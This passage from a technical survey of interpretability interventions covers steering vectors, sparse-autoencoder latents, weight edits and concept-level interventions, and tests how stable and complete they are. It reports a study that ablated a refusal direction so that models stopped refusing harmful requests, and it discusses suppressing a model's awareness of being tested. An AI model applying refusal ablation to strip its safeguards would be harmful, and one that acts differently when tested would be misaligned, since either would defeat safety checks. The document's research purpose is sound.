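where v is what a unit reads and u is what it writes. The order of a sum doesn't matter, so the units can be rearranged in m! ways without changing the function. Three units have 6 orderings and ten have 3,628,800. For the 3,072 units in one MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the number of orderings has more than 9,000 digits.

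Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that ReLU networks can also be rescaled. Multiplying a unit's input weights v by a positive number s and dividing its output weights u by s leaves the unit's contribution unchanged, because ReLU(s v·x) = s ReLU(v·x). A weight can therefore take infinitely many values in networks that compute the same function.

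Consider two small networks with one input:

A: y = 3 ReLU(2x) + 4 ReLU(−x)

B: y = 2 ReLU(−2x) + 6 ReLU(x)

Networks A and B both output 6x for positive x and −4x for negative x. B has the same units as A, but in the opposite order and with different scales. The table gives the output for x = 1 after two interventions.

| Intervention | y in A | y in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| First unit's output weight set to 0 | 0 | 6 |
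| Hidden units set as if x were −1 | 4 | 4 |

The weight edit removes the output in A and does nothing in B. The concept-level intervention has the same effect in both, but it requires different activations, (0, 1) in A and (2, 0) in B, because the two networks represent the concept differently.

This argument applies only to separate networks. Within one network, a weight keeps its position during later training. Researchers can also recognise some weights by their role, as Yu and colleagues did when they identified super weights by the spikes they produce.

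### Across inputs and behaviours

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 sets of two-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as sycophancy. They used two older chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each behaviour, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the model's mean activation on answers that don't show the behaviour from its mean activation on answers that do. They added this vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other. They called the slope of a line fitted to the seven results the steerability. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

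The slopes varied widely, even within one behaviour. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. The average slope can still look like a modest success. For example, if six questions have a slope of 2 and four have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8.

Some of the variation came from irrelevant features of the questions. For some behaviours, the models were easier to steer towards the target answer when it was labelled "A", and for others when it was labelled "B". They were also easier to steer when the target answer was "Yes" instead of "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the labels in the data used to make the vectors, so better balancing would not remove the problem.

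They then added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer before the change mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But steering was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors tended to carry over better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly, though this relationship was weak. That is inconvenient because people often use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

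*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines activations to explain this unreliability, using 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama model. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative examples were well separated along the resulting vector. If the differences point in dissimilar directions, their average may fit few of them well. The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

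The kind of behaviour also matters. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried to produce 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, either by steering at layer 15 or by describing the desired persona in the prompt. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
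| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a disposition but cannot supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. The scores fit this explanation, but Bas and Novak steered at only one layer, and supplying facts may require intervening at another.

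As steering strength increased, the trait score usually rose at moderate strengths and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. This average may overstate how much well-chosen steering lowers relevance, since it includes strengths from 1 to 20.

Bas and Novak also found that the distance between positive and negative examples did not predict which behaviours could be steered (correlation −0.045). How well two groups are separated depends on their spread as well as the distance between them, so this result does not necessarily contradict the thesis, although it seems to. Two groups 4 units apart overlap heavily if each has a spread of 4, while groups 2 units apart are easy to distinguish if each has a spread of 0.5. The result is also difficult to interpret because Bas and Novak describe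 their measure inconsistently, sometimes as a difference in activations and sometimes as a difference in trait scores.

These experiments give no sign that concept-level interventions are more stable across inputs than the alternatives. Adding the same vector doesn't always have the same effect on a concept from one prompt to the next, even though the concept itself may stay the same. Circuits also often match a model only on average, while ROME's weight edits carried over to nearly all paraphrases, though by a lenient measure.

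### Across training seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, so a different random seed may lead it to different latents. Paulo and Belrose tested this with two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order. Because latents have no fixed order, they used an algorithm that pairs the latents of one SAE with those of the other to make the total similarity as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

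Only 42% of the latents were shared, and the figure fell to 30% for larger SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one of them. Some of these had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in another SAE was almost unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

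Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report greater stability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2 and found that a latent from one SAE reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Roughly half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. Their SAEs were smaller, and they compared only decoder directions, so the result is compatible with the lower figures for Pythia and Llama.

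Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents contribute much more to the SAE's copy of the activations and to the model's predictions. Unstable latents are active less often, so they removed four of them for every stable one, but removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to both. Many unstable latents respond to surface details such as fragments of words. An intervention that uses a stable latent is therefore more likely to involve something the model relies on.

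The unstable latents may still describe something real. Suppose that one SAE learns the three directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The directions within each set are orthogonal, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so by the usual threshold the SAEs have no latents in common. A vector along (1, 0, 0) is one latent in the first SAE and a mixture of all three in the second, but adding it to the activations has the same effect either way.

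Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The space spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also fit the unstable latents of other SAEs well. They reproduced the effect with artificial data that contained 80 ordinary directions and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary directions almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, though, the shared space has an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole residual stream, so knowing that a concept lies somewhere in it is little help in finding the concept's direction.

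More training does not solve the problem, since around 8% of the latents remained unstable after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a larger difference, as this table for GPT-2 shows. All four types have about 60 active latents per token. "Explained variance" is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE's copy reproduces.

| Type of SAE | Explained variance (%) | Unstable latents (%) | Stable latents (%) |
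|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6 | 2.8 | 71.6 |
| JumpReLU | 88.4 | 3.4 | 62.0 |
| TopK | 89.2 | 9.8 | 52.2 |

The SAEs with the most reproducible latents leave out the most of what the network represents, but this tradeoff can be reduced. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE was almost as accurate as an ordinary one and had more stable latents.

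Reproducibility is also a useful check on the descriptions given to latents. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared from one seed to another, but an automatic interpreter could still give the latents descriptions that scored well. Shani concludes more generally from the two seed studies that searching for concepts after training gives the weakest guarantee that a concept found is really there.

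However, SAEs with almost no latents in common can be similarly useful for some interventions. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the latents strictly matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAE, and removing latents linked to one class of text affected that class about as selectively. Results on other intervention tests fluctuated, with no consistent benefit from more data.

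The seed problem also arises at the other levels. Several circuits can explain the same behaviour, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that weight subcomponents differed much more between seeds than units learned from activations did.

### Under later fine-tuning

Developers and users often train a model further after its release. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether steering survives this when somebody writes it into the weights. If d is the direction for refusal, with length 1, and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

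W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

The output of W′ has no component along d, since dᵀW′ = dᵀW − dᵀW = 0. Two of the five models received a weaker version of this edit, with a different strength in each layer. Strengthening a direction for brevity in the same way also made each model's answers shorter.

They then trained every weight in the models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters. One method was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate model trained on human preferences scores the answers. Neither dataset was meant to undo the steering, although about 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals.

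| Average over five models | Before steering | After steering | Then SFT | Then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (%) | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 |
| Length of brief answers (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

RLHF preserved both effects almost completely. SFT removed an average of 69% of the effect on refusal across the models, but only 27% of the effect on length. Glass and colleagues think the difference depends on how strongly the training data opposes the steered behaviour. This is plausible because the SFT data contained refusals but little that rewarded long answers, though they did not test it by varying the number of refusals. SFT and RLHF also used different data, so the table doesn't show that one method inherently preserves the effects better than the other.

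Results differed considerably between models. In SOLAR-10.7B, steering lowered the refusal rate from 60% to 4%, and subsequent SFT raised it to 62%. SFT without steering raised the rate from 60% to 79%, so the steered model still refused less often than the one that had only been fine-tuned.

Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the weight edit in any run, and models that regained more of the old behaviour had not reversed significantly more of it. The row dᵀW determines which inputs make W produce output along d, and fine-tuning changed it in a direction nearly at right angles to the original row. For example, if the edit changed the row from (3, 0) to (0, 0), reversing the edit would move the row back towards (3, 0), but the change during fine-tuning was more like a small step towards (0.07, 1).

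Glass and colleagues infer that the models found other ways to refuse. They did not identify these ways or test whether the old direction still controls refusal after fine-tuning. That direction may still play some part, since fine-tuning changed what the matrices write along d about three times as much as what they write along random directions. Either way, checking the weights for the edit is not enough to show that the model still behaves as intended.

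The result reverses the expected order of stability, since the change to the weights lasted but its effect on the concept of refusal often did not. Steering a model while it runs is easy to repair, because one can compute a new vector after each round of training, but that does not make it stable.

### Across models

Networks A and B show how one might carry an intervention from one model to another. On x = 1 and x = −1, A's hidden activations are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and B's are (0, 1) and (2, 0). These two examples determine a linear map from A's activations to B's, in which B's first unit is twice A's second and B's second is half A's first. The map converts any setting of A's hidden units into the corresponding setting of B's. Real models don't compute identical functions, so a map learned from their activations on the same texts can only be approximate.

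*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* identifies which changes of representation leave concept-level interventions intact. It assumes that each concept is computed from its own block of coordinates and that a researcher always sets the whole block. The paper proves that the researcher can then transform the values within each block in any reversible way and rearrange the coordinates without breaking any match between blocks and concepts, as long as they update the record of which block belongs to which concept. Any other reversible change breaks at least one possible match, though a particular match may survive it.

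When a new representation mixes two blocks, a simple intervention on one concept can become one that depends on another. Let x₁ and x₂ be two concepts that can each be 0 or 1. Suppose the new representation stores x₂ unchanged but replaces x₁ with a coordinate that is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they are equal. Setting x₁ to 0 now means setting the new coordinate to the current value of x₂ rather than to a fixed value.

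The paper also tested moving interventions between small real networks. Eleven autoencoders were trained on artificial data generated from four known quantities, two of which served as the concepts. One autoencoder was the reference, and only four of the other ten reproduced the data well enough to be included. Linear maps with a constant offset were fitted between matching blocks. A concept was then set in the reference, and the new block values were carried over to the other networks through these maps. The decoded output was compared with what the data would have been if only that concept had changed. As a share of the data's variance, the error was about 0.7% in the reference and 0.9–1.2% in the other four. Most of this was the autoencoders' own reconstruction error, which was 0.7–0.8% without any intervention.

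The interventions thus transferred well, but under favourable conditions. The autoencoders were built to suit how the data was generated, and the experiment used the true values of the concepts to find the right blocks. The paper leaves real neural representations to future work.

There is indirect evidence that language models also share concepts. Ghosh and colleagues cite research showing that SAE latents span similar spaces even in different models. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, or 0.59 after a change of prompt. They made a separate vector for each model, so they did not test whether a vector made for one model works in the other.

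Functions can also be stable across models, as Sun and Toneva found within model families. For stability, a concept-level description has a clear advantage over a list of weights or attention heads, but less of one over a description of the algorithm.

### The concept and the direction used to reach it

Much of the disagreement about stability disappears once we distinguish a concept from the direction used to change it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* made vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. A behaviour's steerability was therefore more stable across prompt types than the direction of its vector.

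The evidence that concept-level interventions are more stable is strongest when the internal parts change but the task stays the same, as between two training seeds or two models. Even then, only the concept and sometimes a subspace carry over, and the researcher usually has to find the direction again. The evidence does not support the claim across inputs. In the one careful test under fine-tuning, the weight edit lasted but its effect often faded.

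A stable concept can even make an intervention less stable. If a model can represent refusal in several ways, removing one direction leaves the others available, and a little training may be enough for the model to use them. That would explain why the models in Glass and colleagues' experiment could start refusing again without undoing the edit. A concept that survives changes to its parts is useful for describing a model but harder to remove, because the intervention has to deal with every part that can carry it.

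## What do concept-level interventions leave out?

Even if a network never changes, setting a concept in its activations may alter only part of what the network does with that concept. The two-unit network from the first section avoided this problem because its output depended on the input a only through the hidden units. Now add a direct connection from a to the output:

h1 = a + b

h2 = a − b

y = h1 + h2 + 0.5a

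For the input (5, 2), y is 7 + 3 + 2.5 = 12.5. Setting the concept a to 1 in the hidden layer, with b kept at 2, changes h1 to 3 and h2 to −1, as before. But the direct connection still carries the original 5, so y is 3 − 1 + 2.5 = 4.5. Changing the input to (1, 2) gives 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The concept-level intervention lowers y by 8 instead of 10 because it leaves the direct connection unchanged. Reading a from the hidden units would not reveal this, since they give a = 1.

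A concept can affect a transformer's output through many routes that an intervention at one location misses. If a researcher changes the activation along a concept's direction at one token in layer 15, earlier layers have already used the concept, and later attention heads can still read it from other tokens.

Whether a swap test detects the missing route depends on how it compares outputs. Here the correct prediction is 2.5 and the network gives 4.5. A test that compares exact outputs would detect the missing route, but one that only checks whether y is above 10 would miss it, because both numbers are below 10. Tests that record only a language model's final answer can miss a weaker route in the same way.

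### What sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce

Editing SAE latents can change only the part of the activation vector h that those latents capture. The rest is the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h.

Researchers can discard this error or add it back after the edit. Discarding it makes the model's predictions worse in general, as with the GPT-4 SAE that Bushnaq and colleagues cite. Adding it back avoids this damage but also restores any part of the concept that the latents missed.

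The three arrows at 120 degrees show how this happens. When the first two concepts are both active at strength 1, their latents are 0.5 each, so the error contains the other half of each concept. Setting the first latent to zero and adding the error back therefore leaves the first concept at half strength.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined these errors in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map fitted to predict the error vector from the original activations explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The size of the error was easier to predict, and large SAEs mostly struggled with the same tokens as small ones. The SAEs therefore missed much the same content each time, which random noise would not explain.

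A linear map can predict part of the SAE's error and so restore some of what the SAE lost, but it does not break that part down into named concepts that someone could change.

The part of the error that the linear map could not predict may be harder to eliminate. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active latents per token stayed the same. A better method for choosing the active latents reduced the total unexplained variation by 3–5% but hardly affected this part. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the SAE's copy, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

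Later work suggests that the amount of variation an SAE misses is a poor guide to how much it harms the model's predictions. *ReSAE* (2026) removes a linearly predictable part of the activations before training and adds it back when reconstructing them. On Pythia-1.4B, its SAEs explained 78–86% of the variation in the activations, less than ordinary SAEs did, but the model predicted text better with them when they replaced several layers at once. Some of the missing variation evidently matters much more than the rest, so a researcher planning an intervention should check the model's predictions as well as the accuracy of the reconstruction.

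### Concepts that need more than one direction

A larger set of directions would not help with a concept whose values do not lie along a line, such as the days of the week. If the days are equally spaced around a circle, in order, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), with coordinates rounded to two decimals.

The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.21). This point is 1.76 times as far from the centre as any real day, and it is still closer in angle to Thursday than to any other day. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation of about 51 degrees.

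Clamping one coordinate does not work either. Wednesday and Saturday both have a first coordinate of −0.22. Setting Monday's first coordinate to this value gives (−0.22, 0), which is equally far from both. A researcher has to change both coordinates together, which distributed alignment search can do if given a two-dimensional subspace.

SAEs can represent such a shape in two ways, according to research cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). A group of latents may span the whole shape, or each latent may cover only a small region of it. In the second case, the SAE might have a good latent for Tuesday, but a researcher couldn't learn from its list of latents how the network gets from Tuesday to Wednesday.

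Content spread over many dimensions is a further problem for SAEs. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) models an activation as a cue along one direction plus content spread evenly over the rest of a k-dimensional space. An SAE that allows only K active latents keeps the cue if it is strong enough. Of the other content, it keeps at most a share that scales with

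(K log k) / k

If K stays fixed and k rises from 1,000 to 10,000, this limit falls by a factor of 7.5. The proof assumes latents at right angles to each other, which is impossible when an SAE has more latents than dimensions, so the formula does not directly apply to real SAEs. The formula still explains how an SAE could have a clean latent for a surface sign of a process and miss most of the process.

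### Latents that track a concept without controlling it

Researchers often find a latent by checking which texts activate it, and then steer or remove it. The search measures only association, but the intervention works only if the latent affects the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example of a perfect association with no effect. Two units always hold the same number, and the output depends only on the second. The first unit predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone does not change the output. Testing more inputs of the same kind would never reveal this, because the units always change together.

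They prove this more generally. Ordinary prompts show only how a network responds to the changes in activations that they produce. If an edit moves the activations in another direction, correlations and probes cannot determine its effect without further assumptions about the network.

Somebody with access to the network can calculate the effect of a small edit directly. If F is the log-probability of the right answer and Δ is the edit to the activations, the effect is approximately

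average of Δ · ∇F

where ∇F is the sensitivity of F to each activation. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network per prompt.

Guo and colleagues compared this estimate with predictions from linear probes in four models, on ten tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. The first column gives the size of the estimated effect of steering along a latent's direction, as a share of the effect the probe implied. The other two columns show how often each method correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the answer's log-probability.

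| Model | Effect as a share of the probe's prediction, median (%) | Direction right, gradient (%) | Direction right, probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6 | 92 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2 | 91 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8 | 93 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 97 | 35 |

The probes did worse than coin tosses partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. They read only the last token of the prompt, but many latents acted from earlier tokens. Averaging over all tokens fixed most of this problem, but the probes still overstated the effects.

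One prompt shows how relying on such rankings can go wrong. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 34.9%. Removing the latent that an association-based method ranked first barely changed the probability. Removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

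Removing latents selected by estimated effect changed the answers to new prompts more than removing latents selected by correlation or probe coefficient, for every combination of model and task. But the estimates became unreliable under very strong steering. A large effect also doesn't show that a latent means what its label says, so selecting by effect complements the search for meaningful latents but cannot replace it.

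Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested latents in a toy model that represented 22 known features in eight dimensions. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features had a latent that closely matched the feature's direction but was never active when the feature was present. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 did. Removing such a latent has no effect, despite the matching direction.

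Some of these failures come from superposition. Suppose a network stores one feature as v and another as −v. An SAE may learn a latent with direction v that is active for the first feature but never for the second. Researchers often ignore the sign when they compare directions, so this latent also counts as a perfect match for the second feature. Yet it can't be used to monitor the second feature, and removing it leaves that feature unchanged. Its direction is still useful for steering, because adding −v to the activations strengthens the second feature.

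Bal also checked an SAE for GPT-2 against 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a matching latent, and one of those latents was inactive when its concept was present. Seven latents are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models.

### Latents that work like pointers

A latent can be very important without having a fixed effect on the output. Hoang and colleagues borrow a distinction from programming between a value, which is a piece of information, and a pointer, which is the address where a value is stored. A latent for Paris is like a value because it represents much the same information in every text. A latent that helps the model copy an earlier word is more like a pointer, because its contribution depends on which word is there.

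They looked for pointer-like latents in Gemma-2-2B using four tasks that require information from the prompt. In one task, a random sequence of words appears twice and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. They selected latents that were active in at least 90% of the examples and removed them together. The table gives the results for one type of SAE, on examples that the model normally gets right.

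| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy afterwards (%) | Accuracy after removing similar random latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Matching words to labels | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Applying made-up rules | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

Thus, a handful of the roughly 65,000 latents were important for each task. Hoang and colleagues then removed each latent separately in many contexts and recorded how the logits changed. If a latent worked like a steering direction, these changes would point the same way each time. Across the four tasks and three types of SAE, they did so for only 3 of the 239 selected latents. Another 3 had effects confined to a few directions, 74 had scattered effects, and the other 159 did not fit any of these categories.

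Value-like latents, identified by changing the country that the model associates with a city, had more orderly effects. Among those with enough data, 14–36% had effects with some low-dimensional structure, depending on the type of SAE. But only 25 of 10,632 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction.

The effects of pointer-like latents look scattered partly because researchers measure them in logits. A latent that always makes the model less likely to copy the right word changes the logits differently depending on whether that word is "apple" or "car". A researcher can use such a latent to switch copying off, but making the model copy a particular word would require an edit that also depends on the prompt.

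The S-inhibition heads in the indirect object circuit also act like pointers, since they mostly transmit a position in the sentence rather than a name. Hoang and colleagues studied only one layer of one fairly small model, so pointer-like latents may be more or less common in other layers and models.

### Activations that no input produces

A concept-level edit can also go wrong by putting the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that swapping coordinates will eventually produce points outside the natural activations unless those activations fill a box aligned with the axes.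 The paper also notes that some experiments multiply feature values by up to 15.

The paper tested whether this happens in practice with three methods in language models: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them, and swapping subspaces found by distributed alignment search. It compared natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than when natural activations were compared with each other, even when the intervention had the intended effect on behaviour.

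Such a departure is harmless if later computations ignore it. When the next layer multiplies h by a matrix W, adding a vector v for which Wv = 0 changes nothing:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

The same applies if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate and the edit changes only its size.

A small network from the paper illustrates the harmful case. It has four inputs and three hidden units:

u1 = ReLU(0.75x1 + 0.25x2 + 0.5x4 − 0.5)

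u2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)

The network assigns an input to class A if u1 + u2 + u3 is positive. Class A has two natural examples, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has two, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which serves as a steering vector from B to A.

| Activations | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
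| Class A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first example, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second example, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering succeeds on both examples of class B, but on the first it works only through u3, which is zero on every natural input. Much as in the subspace illusion, that success provides no evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

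The unused unit can also change the network's choice in some contexts. The paper adds a final layer with a third class, C, and a number that represents the context. When the first example is steered, the network chooses A if this number is below 0.75 and C if it is above. Without steering, no value below 1 leads to C. Someone who tested the vector only in contexts with values below 0.75 would not see the switch to C.

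One remedy is to train the intervention to keep the activations it produces close to natural ones. For each swap, the researcher averages natural activations that have the intended concept values and penalises the intervened activation's distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence from natural activations without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In an artificial task, interventions with less divergence also tended to work better on classes left out of training. According to the paper, staying closer to natural activations lowers the risk of using unnatural pathways but does not rule it out.

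### A handle is not always a bottleneck

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, call a set of latents a causal handle if changing it changes the behaviour. The set is a complete bottleneck only if no other small change to the residual stream can restore the behaviour while the intervention is active. They conclude that a behaviour suppressed through SAE latents can return through other directions.

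In the original two-unit network, the input could affect y only through the hidden-layer concept a, so setting that concept to 1 made y equal 2 whatever the input. With the direct connection, y is 2 + 0.5a, where a is still the value from the input. Changing the hidden-layer concept still has a strong effect on y, but y can now also change while the concept is held fixed.

Most experiments can establish only that a direction affects a behaviour. Even if steering along it stops the behaviour on a thousand prompts, the network may have other ways of producing the behaviour that weren't needed on those prompts. Self-repair makes these harder to find, because some components contribute little until others fail.

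### When an incomplete intervention is enough

An incomplete intervention can still be useful. In the extended example, a y of 4.5 is good enough if the aim is to bring y below 5, but not if the aim is to make the network act as though a were 1.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites practical successes of this kind, including two that did not require a full account of the network. In one, medical experts corrected the concepts in a concept bottleneck model that assesses knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, which significantly improved its predictions. In the other, researchers used SAEs trained on code to change how a model handled regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text.

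*Addressing divergent representations* also suggests that a large enough set of tests can meet the needs of many practical projects, even though current methods don't provide a complete understanding.

This argument is good when the tests resemble the inputs that matter, but weaker when the inputs change. Lee and colleagues give an example in which every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes a translation masculine might then represent either "doctor" or "male". The two readings predict the same results on that data but different results for text about female doctors, and an edit meant to remove a bias about professions may instead remove correct information about gender.

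It is also weaker when something pushes the behaviour to return, as fine-tuning did in the experiment by Glass and colleagues. This pressure might affect an intervention that has to keep a dangerous ability disabled, but not one that only has to change the tone of current answers.

Incompleteness matters most when an intervention has little or no effect. A large change in behaviour shows that the edited directions matter, even if the concept also affects behaviour through other routes. Little or no change could mean that the concept doesn't affect the behaviour, or that the edit missed the routes through which it does. If developers suppress a model's representation of being tested and the model still behaves well, they need evidence that the suppression was thorough before concluding that the good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising the test.

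## Which level works better on the same task, and can levels be combined?

Most steering experiments don't show whether changing the weights would have worked better. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, observe that researchers mainly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. A few studies do train interventions at different levels on the same examples, which makes the comparison fair because a weight edit, a LoRA adapter and a steering vector all work by changing a layer's output.

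### One formula for weight edits and steering

Take a layer that receives h and computes Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a bias. Xu and colleagues write the layer's output after an intervention as

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Here ΔW and Δb are the changes to the weights and the bias, and m₁ and m₂ set their strength. Subtracting the original output leaves

change in output = m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb

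A full edit to a layer can change both its weight matrix, by ΔW, and its bias, by Δb. LoRA normally leaves the bias unchanged and builds ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. A steering vector changes only the bias, with the vector as Δb. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a full edit has 1,001,000 numbers to learn, a LoRA adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 and a steering vector has 1,000.

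Only the first term contains h. Suppose ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). It changes the output by (0, 2) when h is (2, 1), and not at all when h is (0, 3). Adding the steering vector (0, 2) changes the output by (0, 2) in both cases. A weight edit can therefore change the output for some inputs and not others. If the first coordinate of h were always close to 2, though, the two interventions would have nearly the same effect.

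Some concept-level interventions need both terms. For example, clamping a direction changes the output by an amount that depends on the output's current projection onto that direction. An interchange intervention doesn't fit the formula because it uses a value from a run on another input.

The formula also covers weight arithmetic, in which a researcher subtracts a model's original weights from those of a fine-tuned version, scales the difference and adds it back. A negative scale should push the model away from the trained behaviour. Xu and colleagues compare trained weight changes, scaled in this way, with steering vectors, so their experiments also test weight arithmetic, though only on a single matrix.

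### Preference and utility

They needed one score for the intended effect and another for the damage. For each question, they took an answer that expresses the concept and a matching answer that expresses its opposite. If the model gives these answers the probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Suppose an intervention lowers P₊ from 0.3 to 0.18 and P₋ from 0.1 to 0.02. Preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20 because the ratio goes from 3 to 9. Utility falls from −0.41 to −1.39 because the two answers now have a combined probability of 0.2 instead of 0.4. Utility is a narrow measure of usefulness because it falls whenever the model shifts probability from these two answers to a third, even a good one.

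Xu and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on psychopathic personality traits, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They compared three interventions, which were editing the second MLP matrix directly, editing it with LoRA, and adding a vector to the residual stream. Plotted against intervention strength, preference and utility followed curves of much the same shape for all three. As the strength moved away from zero, the preference curve was roughly straight at first, then bent and flattened. Utility was highest near zero and fell in both directions before levelling off.

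To explain this, they assume that activations on ordinary inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that later layers work reliably only close to it. Stronger interventions move the activations further away. They model the remaining reliability as

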